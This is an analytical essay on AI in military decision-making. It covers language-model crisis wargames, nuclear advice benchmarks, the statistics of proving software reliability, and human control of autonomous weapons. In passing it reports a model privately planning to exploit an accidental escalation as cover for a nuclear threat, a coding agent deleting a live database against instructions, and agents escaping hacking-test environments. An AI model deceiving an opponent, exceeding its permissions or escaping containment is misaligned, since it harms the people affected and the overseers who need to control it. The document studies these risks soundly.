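According to the RAND study, the risk of escalation depends on which parts of a force are automated. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in harm's way are machines. Nobody dies when an unmanned aircraft is lost, so there is less pressure to retaliate. The most dangerous combination is machines making the decisions when most of the forces in harm's way are people. The lower risk with unmanned forces is consistent with what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called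 off a retaliatory strike, explaining that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Iran might not have fired at an aircraft with a crew.

Those who favour automation can also draw an argument from RAND's game. The allies kept people in charge of decisions, which left them reacting while China chose when to escalate. A commander could reasonably conclude that keeping humans in control means losing the initiative. But this was one game with imaginary machines, and other players might have reached a different outcome. China's lead also depended on the game stopping when it did.

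### Language models as national leaders

A machine can affect a crisis without controlling any weapon. Decision-support software sorts information or recommends actions but does not carry them out. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that such systems will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. Since 2024, researchers have tested part of this claim by giving large language models crises to manage.

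*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design of an influential early experiment published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024. One language model at a time played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones.

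Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. It is the only one of these experiments with a human comparison group. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. But the game had no nuclear options, and developers have since replaced the models in both 2024 experiments several times.

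Elbaum and Panter then asked whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each country's actions from −2 for peaceful ones to 60 for nuclear attack. They cut the average score by 48% by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to 0.01. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. A summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, but telling the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted reduced it by 57%. With that instruction, nuclear actions across ten simulations fell from about six to none.

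They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. The experiment shows that some of the aggression in earlier studies came from careless use, and that users can reduce it with little effort. But it tested only one model, and even with the best instruction the average score still rose over the 14 days. It also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored very well. And if a 50-word instruction can make a model much calmer, a staff officer who wants a forceful option could probably write one that makes it more aggressive.

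### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. Each game involved two nuclear-armed countries, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. There were 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one. They chose at the same time, and their actions could differ from their announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

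The tournament's most striking figure is 95%, which the paper uses in two ways. In 95% of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, for example by moving them forward. The paper also reports that 95% of games reached "tactical" use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. All-out "strategic" nuclear war was much rarer:

| Level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Either side |
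|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three times |

The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne's scale places threats to destroy cities above tactical strikes, so a side that made such a threat without having fired a nuclear weapon would still be counted as having used tactical weapons. The paper mentions three threats of this kind.

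Only one of the three strategic attacks, by Gemini, was deliberate, and the other two were accidents generated by the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew that the change was accidental. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

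Accidents happened in 86% of games, so the tournament tested misreading as well as aggression. The models could have publicly explained that an escalation was unintended, but sometimes they planned to exploit the confusion instead. In one case, Claude wrote in its private reasoning that its rival might mistake an accident for part of a deliberate strategy, which could provide cover for a real nuclear threat.

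GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached the tactical level or above 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. This suggests that a model could pass a safety test in a slow crisis and behave very differently in a fast one. But the deadline scenarios also had different plots, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

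The scenarios gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In one about an expected nuclear attack, the instructions included the warning "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." When Gemini chose all-out war in this scenario, it was partly accepting the premise it had been given. The scoring also rewarded force, because the side that chose the more violent action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game even after nuclear strikes. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but under these rules a concession would usually have brought a model closer to defeat.

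Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain the escalation. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Asking for advice instead

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested something closer to what an adviser does. Eight models recommended a course of action in expert-written scenarios, with no opponent to beat and no score. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed country had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, and asked each model each question five times.

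The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers to these questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model that picked at random from the five options would have recommended one or the other 40% of the time.

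These results look far more reassuring than Payne's, but part of the difference comes from how each study counted. Payne counted games that included nuclear use, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. Reaching 95% would take about a 9% chance per choice. The models still seem to have been more likely to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games, but by less than comparing 95% with 2% suggests.

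If the models are used as advisers, their inconsistency may be a more serious problem than their aggression. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options, although only the order of the options had changed. DeepSeek did this 42% of the time. An official who asked it once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended nuclear use most often.

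The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier study by Jensen and others, on wider questions of foreign policy, in which models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain, so findings about one kind of question may not hold for another. Jensen and colleagues also note that advice should sometimes depend on the country, since some states have policies that threaten early nuclear use.

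Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. These increases were much smaller than the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, perhaps because a single question can't build up the pressure of a game the model is about to lose.

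### From a model's answer to a leader's decision

None of these experiments shows that a model would make a real crisis worse, because none measured how leaders respond to its advice. People often accept what machines tell them, but a president might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or ask why the software had made it. The models also worked without the documents and tools that a government system would have, which is why Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately.

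The experiments on nuclear decisions also had no human players for comparison. The record since 1945, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war, is a poor substitute because leaders have faced only a few crises in which they might have used one. People in a game also know that nobody will die, so they may escalate more readily than real leaders. The human players in RAND's wargame, for example, went from a blockade to a missile attack on two fleets. Lamparth's comparison of models with human experts is better evidence that models can be more aggressive than people, but it used older models, and the experts had no nuclear weapons to use.

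The evidence supports a narrower worry than Johnson's. Language models can recommend very forceful action, their advice can change when nothing important in the situation has changed, and a calm answer to one question doesn't show how a model will respond under pressure. These findings are enough to reject a single answer from an untested model as advice in a nuclear crisis, but they don't show that every AI adviser would be destabilising.

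### How AI could slow a crisis

The case for AI advisers starts from how badly people can decide under pressure. In the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike. They settled on a naval blockade only after several days of argument, and they had that time because the Soviets didn't yet know the Americans had found the missiles. In a faster crisis, leaders might not have time to reach the better option. Elbaum and Panter note that language models can read far more material than people, and that planners can use them to run many more wargames. A good system might set out several choices between doing nothing and bombing, and suggest how the enemy would interpret each one.

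Some evidence suggests that models can offer options beyond those they are given. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions, adding "None of the above" as a choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 28 of 72 about other nuclear questions. They usually combined or qualified the listed options, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure. Most of the alternatives were close to what the same model had recommended before. Of the 12 alternatives that differed, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a short list of military choices can keep a model from giving milder advice that it would otherwise give.

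Payne's games give mixed evidence on whether models could help leaders understand an enemy. Claude predicted its opponent's next move fairly accurately 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. But in 6–11% of their predictions, the models badly underestimated how violent the next move would be, and some of these mistakes came just before the model that made them lost. Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to hold back because GPT-5.2 had done so before. A leader who had come to rely on a model's good predictions would be poorly prepared for an attack far more violent than the model predicted.

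Supporters also value a machine's lack of fear and anger. A calm adviser would be useful to a leader who wanted revenge. But fear probably helped Kennedy and Khrushchev to step back in 1962, and Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they don't feel fear. Software might be most useful for questioning a plan rather than choosing one. It could look for evidence that an attack was accidental, or for a reply that the enemy was unlikely to misread. Officials could also ask a model the same question several times and show leaders all the answers, to reveal when its advice was unstable.

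Whether any of this slows a crisis depends on what governments do with the time it saves. Suppose a staff needs two hours to analyse an attack and a leader has three hours to respond. If software cuts the analysis to ten minutes, the leader has almost three hours to think instead of one. But the leader might instead respond after half an hour to act before the enemy does. An enemy that has similar software and expects this will hurry too, leaving both leaders less time to think than they had before.

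## What it would take to know that an AI system is reliable enough

A government that expects its enemy to hurry will be tempted to let software decide more, and will want to know whether the software is good enough. Many people say that a person must authorise a nuclear launch until the reliability of AI is well understood. They presumably mean until someone shows that the system is reliable enough, since engineers could understand a system's reliability well and find that it is poor. This leaves open how often the system may fail and what evidence would be enough.

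### Which failures count

Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim about reliability means something only if it defines failure, states the conditions of use and comes with evidence. A system with authority to launch could fail by launching when there is no attack or by not responding to a real one. Testers would have to measure how often each failure occurs and how that changes when an enemy is trying to deceive the system.

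A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a system would recognise a real attack. A program that dismissed every alarm would have been right about all 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated between January 1979 and June 1980, but it would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

Wrong launches also need a much stricter limit than missed attacks. Deterrence can work despite some doubt about retaliation, so a system that missed one attack in 100 might still deter. In the earlier calculation for a dead hand, which used invented figures, the machine was worth having only if the yearly chance of a wrong launch was below 0.05%. Suppose a launch-on-warning system had to meet the same limit while judging 100 alarms a year, roughly the American rate in 1979 and 1980. It could launch wrongly on no more than five false alarms in a million, so a limit of one in a million is strict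 but not absurd.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system has the same chance, *p*, of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need a clean run so long that a system at that limit would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

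After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. For 99% confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the number to 4.6 million. If one trial fails, testers need about 4.7 million trials in total for 95% confidence.

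At 100 real alarms a year, three million trials would take 30,000 years. Butler and Finelli described a similar problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, as an aircraft's controls might require. Testing one copy in real time would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They listed arming nuclear warheads among the uses that raised the same concern.

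But supporters of automation can take some hope from their calculations. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail on a long mission. A system that handles one input a day has far fewer, and testing it would take about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. A launch system that judges occasional alarms is closer to the second system. If each simulated alarm took one second, a single computer could run three million in 35 days, and 100 computers could do it in about eight hours.

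Ashmore (2014), who worked at a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. So the problem of running enough trials can be overcome, but making the trials resemble what the system would face in a real crisis is much harder.

### Why the trials would not match a war

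According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the formula holds only if the tests have exactly the same mix of inputs as later use and the testers detect every failure. The mix matters because one unusual input can make a program fail. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ordinary use would have added thousands of successful hours to its record without exposing the fault.

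Engineers could connect a launch system to live sensors, without giving it the power to launch, and record what it would have done. This would be a valuable test, and it would produce a lot of real data on how the system behaves when there is no attack. But most of the data would come from quiet days, and the system would matter most in a crisis, when forces are moving and sensors may be failing.

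There is no equivalent way to measure missed attacks. Even showing that a system misses fewer than one nuclear attack in 100 would require data from about 300 real attacks. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that self-driving cars have plenty of real data to learn from and still make occasional lethal mistakes. The European Leadership Network expects that developers would have to train an AI model for nuclear warning largely on synthetic data.

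A simulation can produce millions of attacks, but they will all follow its designers' ideas of what an attack looks like. Suppose it covers 99.9% of the situations the system will meet, and the system never fails in those but fails one time in ten in the remaining 0.1%. Its real failure rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit of one in a million, and no number of simulated trials would reveal this. In 1983, sunlit clouds fooled Soviet satellites, and a simulation that left out such clouds could have run for years without exposing the problem.

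### Enemies, updates and shared faults

The formula assumes that situations arise at random, but an enemy who finds an input that fools the system can use it whenever he likes, making a rare failure common. He would usually want the system to miss his attack rather than launch at him, although a third party might want to start a war between two others. Mishra and Reiner count reliable resistance to attempts to fool an AI system among the technical problems that may take longer to solve. The Federation of American Scientists recommends simulating a range of known attacks against both the AI system and its operators. This would find some weaknesses, but even if the testers fail to fool the system, an enemy might succeed with a method they didn't try.

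Pan and colleagues write that test results may no longer hold after a change to the model, its data or its tools, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. Even a repair can introduce a new fault. A military that must respond quickly to new enemy weapons can't freeze its software for years to keep old test results valid.

Measuring how quickly a program improves as developers fix it is unlikely to save them much testing. Butler and Finelli examined this using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard once they had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

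Another shortcut is to run several programs and act only if they agree, as the fuller design for an American dead hand proposed. This shortcut depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 trials will fail together only once in a million, and testers could check each one with a few thousand trials. But people who write programs separately often make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. AI models may have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their separate failure rates.

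Testing the programs together would catch shared faults only if it went on long enough. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs failed independently.

### What tests of current AI agents show

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some tools fail.

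The newer agents were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable by the study's measures. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time, and many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. However, recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke the customer-service rules much less often. Serious violations were rare but still happened.

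The study defines reliability separately from success, which affects what its results mean for a military. It measures how consistent outcomes are as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten. The newer agents fail less often than the old ones, even though their reliability has improved only slightly, but it remains hard to know when they will fail. The study left out deliberate attacks. Its newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better.

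An agent that is right nine times in ten can be very useful to someone who checks its work. Without a check, it has only a 59% chance of getting five tasks right in a row, if its errors are independent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more an agent acts alone, the more reliable it should have to be.

Agents have also done things that nobody authorised. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. According to Pan and colleagues, agents being tested on their hacking skills in 2026 got out of the test environments and affected real systems. Some safeguards were weaker than usual or switched off during these tests, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many similar tests ended safely.

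Even so, a few documented cases are enough to show that telling an agent to stay within its limits does not reliably work. Pan and colleagues recommend permissions that a separate mechanism enforces and the agent cannot change. Nuclear forces already use something similar in the form of unlock codes. An AI adviser without the codes cannot launch a missile, whatever it concludes, though it could still mislead the people who have them.

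### How far this applies to military software

These agents are very different from most software in nuclear command. According to Mishra and Reiner, the AI entering these systems is narrow, meaning it does one specific job. A rule-based program gives the same answer when an officer asks again, and a program that only classifies radar tracks has no tools it could use to exceed its authority. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues that military work should be left to functions that engineers have tested and accredited for a single task.

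Narrow software also comes closer to meeting the conditions for statistical testing. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that some protection systems in nuclear power plants return to a fixed starting state after each use, so testers can treat each use as a separate trial. But a narrow program can give the same wrong answer every time. The Patriot system did one job and still mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The failures of general-purpose agents are therefore weak evidence about a radar classifier, and much better evidence about a language model that summarises intelligence or advises a president.

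Whether a system is reliable enough also depends on what it is used for. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes lower-risk uses as those where little is at stake, people have time to review the output, success is easy to judge, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Predicting when a pump will break meets most of these conditions, but deciding whether to launch before incoming missiles land meets almost none of them.

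### People have not passed this test either

Supporters of automation can object that nobody has shown that people make fewer than one wrong decision in a million. By the same formula, the 147 possible threats that American officers evaluated without a launch show only that the rate of wrong launches was below about 2% per evaluation. Some 60 years of missile warning without a mistaken launch show only that the yearly chance of one was below about 5%, a bound 100 times the limit in the dead-hand example. Even these bounds may be too low because of survivorship bias.

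The United States regularly tests its nuclear command system, including through simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. But the analysis also says that the performance figures are classified and that the overall probability of carrying out a valid order is unknown. These exercises mainly test whether an order would get through, not whether a president would recognise a false warning. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* also criticises persistent complacency in training warning crews for a surprise attack.

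A fair test would compare the machine with real officers, who also make mistakes. It would give the same simulated attacks and false alarms to officers alone, to the machine alone, and to both together. No public study appears to have done this for nuclear warning. Such a study might find something similar to Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, in which students with an automated aid did better than students alone, but barely better than the aid alone.

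For a launch, the result would depend heavily on how independently the person judged. In the table, which uses invented figures, both the person and the machine must favour a launch when they work together. The deferential officer approves 80% of the machine's wrong recommendations to launch and 99% of its correct ones.

| Who decides | Wrong launches per 100,000 false alarms | Real attacks missed per 100 |
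|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 | 5 |
| Machine alone | 100 | 1 |
| Both, with an independent officer | 1 | About 6 |
| Both, with a deferential officer | 80 | About 2 |

In this example, the machine alone does better than the person alone on both measures. Adding an officer who judges independently still cuts wrong launches to a hundredth of the machine's total, while adding one who tends to defer to the machine cuts them by only a fifth. Human authorisation can therefore be worthwhile even if people are less accurate than machines, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes at the same time. It also means that more real attacks get no response before they land, which matters less to a country whose submarines would survive.

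The same calculation supports letting a machine block a launch that a person has ordered. This could protect against a president who had misread a warning, but a fault in the machine could also block a valid order, and commanders would be reluctant to accept that risk.

### Whether any result should end the requirement

A proposal in War on the Rocks would have states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, instead of relying only on promises of human oversight. One advantage is that this limit would apply to the whole system, including its people. But governments couldn't observe the probability directly, so they would have to estimate it from models and component tests, and each would have an interest in a low estimate.

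Other industries accept software without direct proof of its reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the main international standard for safety software sets reliability targets and recommends development methods, but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets the targets. Advocates of automation can reasonably ask why a launch system should face a stricter rule than an airliner. One answer is that aircraft fly millions of hours and investigators learn from each crash, while the first serious failure of a launch system might leave no chance to correct it. A mathematical proof that the code follows its specification wouldn't be enough either, since the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* followed its specification and still caused a catastrophe.

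A missile can't be recalled after launch, so even a small doubt about the machine matters more than it would elsewhere. This is one reason to keep requiring human authorisation whatever the tests show. Supporters of automation reply that a president's mistake is just as permanent, and that failing to deter an attack can be too. They are right that irreversibility alone doesn't favour people over machines, since it favours whichever arrangement leads to the fewest wrong launches. A good enough machine might one day make fewer of them alone than with a person, if the person added only delay and confusion.

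The argument that someone must be accountable for a launch doesn't depend on error rates. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that launch decisions should remain with human leaders alone. But leaders could be held accountable for switching on an automatic system, just as they are for other standing orders. A trial after a nuclear war may also be unrealistic, and a country's people might prefer a lower chance of dying to having someone to blame.

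That last reply is strong if the machine really is safer. But accountability also influences the decision itself, because a leader who must personally order a launch has a reason to ask whether the warning is true. A leader who approved a system months earlier is accountable for a policy, and could not have considered the facts of an attack that had not yet happened. If the system launches wrongly, the leader can blame the engineers, and the engineers can blame the testers.

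Whether this is worth a higher risk of accidental war is a moral judgement that testing cannot settle. Requiring human authorisation "until" an AI system is shown to be reliable enough and requiring it "always" lead to the same rule for nuclear launch today, because nobody can produce the evidence to meet the condition. But a government under pressure that had promised only "until" could point to three million successful simulations and declare the condition met. With many conventional weapons, the condition might be met, because armies can test them on ranges, observe their failures and correct them.

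## Human authorisation of autonomous weapons in conventional war

Militaries decided long ago that some conventional weapons could fire without a person approving each shot. Warships have carried automatic guns such as the Phalanx since around 1980, and few people object to them. Most of the disagreement is about weapons that find their own targets on land, where civilians live, and especially about weapons that attack people.

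### Approving a target or a type of target

An operator can approve a particular target, such as a tank visible on a screen. A commander can instead approve a type of target, an area and a time limit, such as any tank in one valley during the next 30 minutes, and let the weapon attack whatever fits. Only the first kind of approval keeps a human in the loop. With the second, people are at best on the loop, meaning that they can monitor the weapon and stop it, and they are out of the loop if it loses contact.

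The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, counts a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own target from an approved type. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). The same article says that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

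Soldiers have long used weapons they can't call back. A gunner who fires a shell at a point on a map can't stop it if a school bus drives up, but the gunner did choose that point. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon instead chooses a description of a target, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that description.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator is steering a small attack drone using video from its camera. When the drone is 500 metres from a tank, enemy jamming blocks the radio link. At 90 kilometres an hour, it is about 20 seconds from impact.

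If the drone's designers allow it to attack only under live control, it lands, crashes or flies home. The tank survives, and so does anyone beside it whom the operator would have noticed at the last moment.

If the operator has already marked the tank, software can follow it in the camera image and steer the drone into it. A person has authorised this specific attack but can no longer cancel it, even if the crew climb out with their hands up.

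If the operator has not marked a target, but the drone has permission to attack any tank in the area, it can keep searching alone. The only human authorisation for the attack that follows is the earlier approval of the type of target. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that a lost link would not lead the weapon to select a target that no operator had chosen.

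The danger of the search depends on where the drone is. Suppose its software recognises 95% of enemy tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks (these figures are invented). On a stretch of the front with ten tanks and ten other vehicles, it would flag an average of 9.5 tanks and 0.1 other vehicles, so about 1% of its flags would be mistakes. On a road behind the front with two tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 1.9 tanks and five civilian vehicles, so over 70% would be mistakes. Nuclear warning systems have the same problem because real attacks are rare, but a commander who sends out a drone can choose a place where most vehicles are military.

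Limiting the search time also reduces the risk of error. If one civilian vehicle passes every minute, a weapon that searches for ten minutes has about a 10% chance of mistaking at least one for a tank. Over four hours, the chance is about 91%. A longer search also leaves more time for the situation to change, for example if refugees start using the road.

### Three standards for human control

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets out American policy. SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous* quotes its best-known phrase, which says that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. The phrase does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the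 situation, and that a person can exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley could therefore comply with the directive without seeing any of them.

Instead, the directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. They consider whether the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the intended time and area. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review. The approach is flexible enough to cover both a ship's gun and a tank-hunting drone, but "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

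Many campaigners and governments prefer the standard of meaningful human control, a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Its definition is disputed, but the common idea is that a person must understand, direct and answer for an attack, not merely approve it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. The weapon's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the need to spare civilians, and to the facts that bear on them. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the weapon could do and their own moral responsibility for its actions.

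This standard can be stricter than requiring a human in the loop. Someone who spent 20 seconds approving a name on a target list, as an Israeli officer described doing in Gaza, was in the loop but hardly exercised meaningful control. The standard can also be looser, because a commander who understood a weapon well and limited it carefully might meet both conditions without approving each target. In the Geneva talks, the chair's draft used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In September 2025, delegates were still debating what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

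The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants firmer limits on what the weapons may attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also supports banning those triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or designed to recognise people as targets. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase to define them.

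The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. It gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers, which this rule would exclude. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

The table applies the American directive and the ICRC's proposals to four weapons, alongside a strict rule that a person must approve every target.

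| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposals | A person approves every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a tank its operator chose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Possible, after senior review | Possible, if users can predict and limit its effects | Forbidden |
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | Possible, after senior review | Forbidden | Forbidden |
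| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Allowed, without that review | Allowed | Forbidden |

The ICRC's proposals therefore do not require a human in the loop. They would allow a machine to choose which tank to destroy, even if this kills the crew, but not which soldier to shoot.

### The case for more autonomy

Ukraine provides the best evidence that jamming is a serious problem. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, along with pilot skill. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS reported the same year that software that can guide a drone by itself could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would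 be valuable to an army short of soldiers and ammunition.

Most of this evidence is about drones finishing an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, and it shows much less about drones that choose their own targets. A News notes that public information doesn't always reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack. Both armies in Ukraine also steer drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them, which avoids jamming and keeps the pilot in control. This weakens the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, though the case for autonomy remains because the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

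The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest for missile defence. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away will hit in about 80 seconds. At three times that speed it will hit in less than 30, and several may arrive together. A sailor who had to approve each shot might not have time to approve them all. The Patriot accidents in Iraq show the danger of trusting such systems near friendly aircraft, but for a ship under attack, waiting for approval may be more dangerous.

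Drone swarms would make the same difficulty common on land. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check a target, checking one for each of 100 drones takes 50 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. Ten operators could do it in five minutes, but they would need 100 working video links, and jamming might cut many of them.

American planners also expect their rivals to automate. According to a revised Pentagon targeting manual quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." "May" is reasonable because the need depends on the task. A faster enemy is a reason to automate a ship's defences, but not necessarily to let a drone choose which building to bomb.

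Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than people. Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that these weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm under the laws of war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Russia's conduct in Ukraine undermines its credibility on this subject, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. In August 2021, American operators watched a man's car in Kabul for about eight hours, decided he was a terrorist, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had plenty of time, and a person approved the strike. Software that recognised children in the video might have prevented the deaths.

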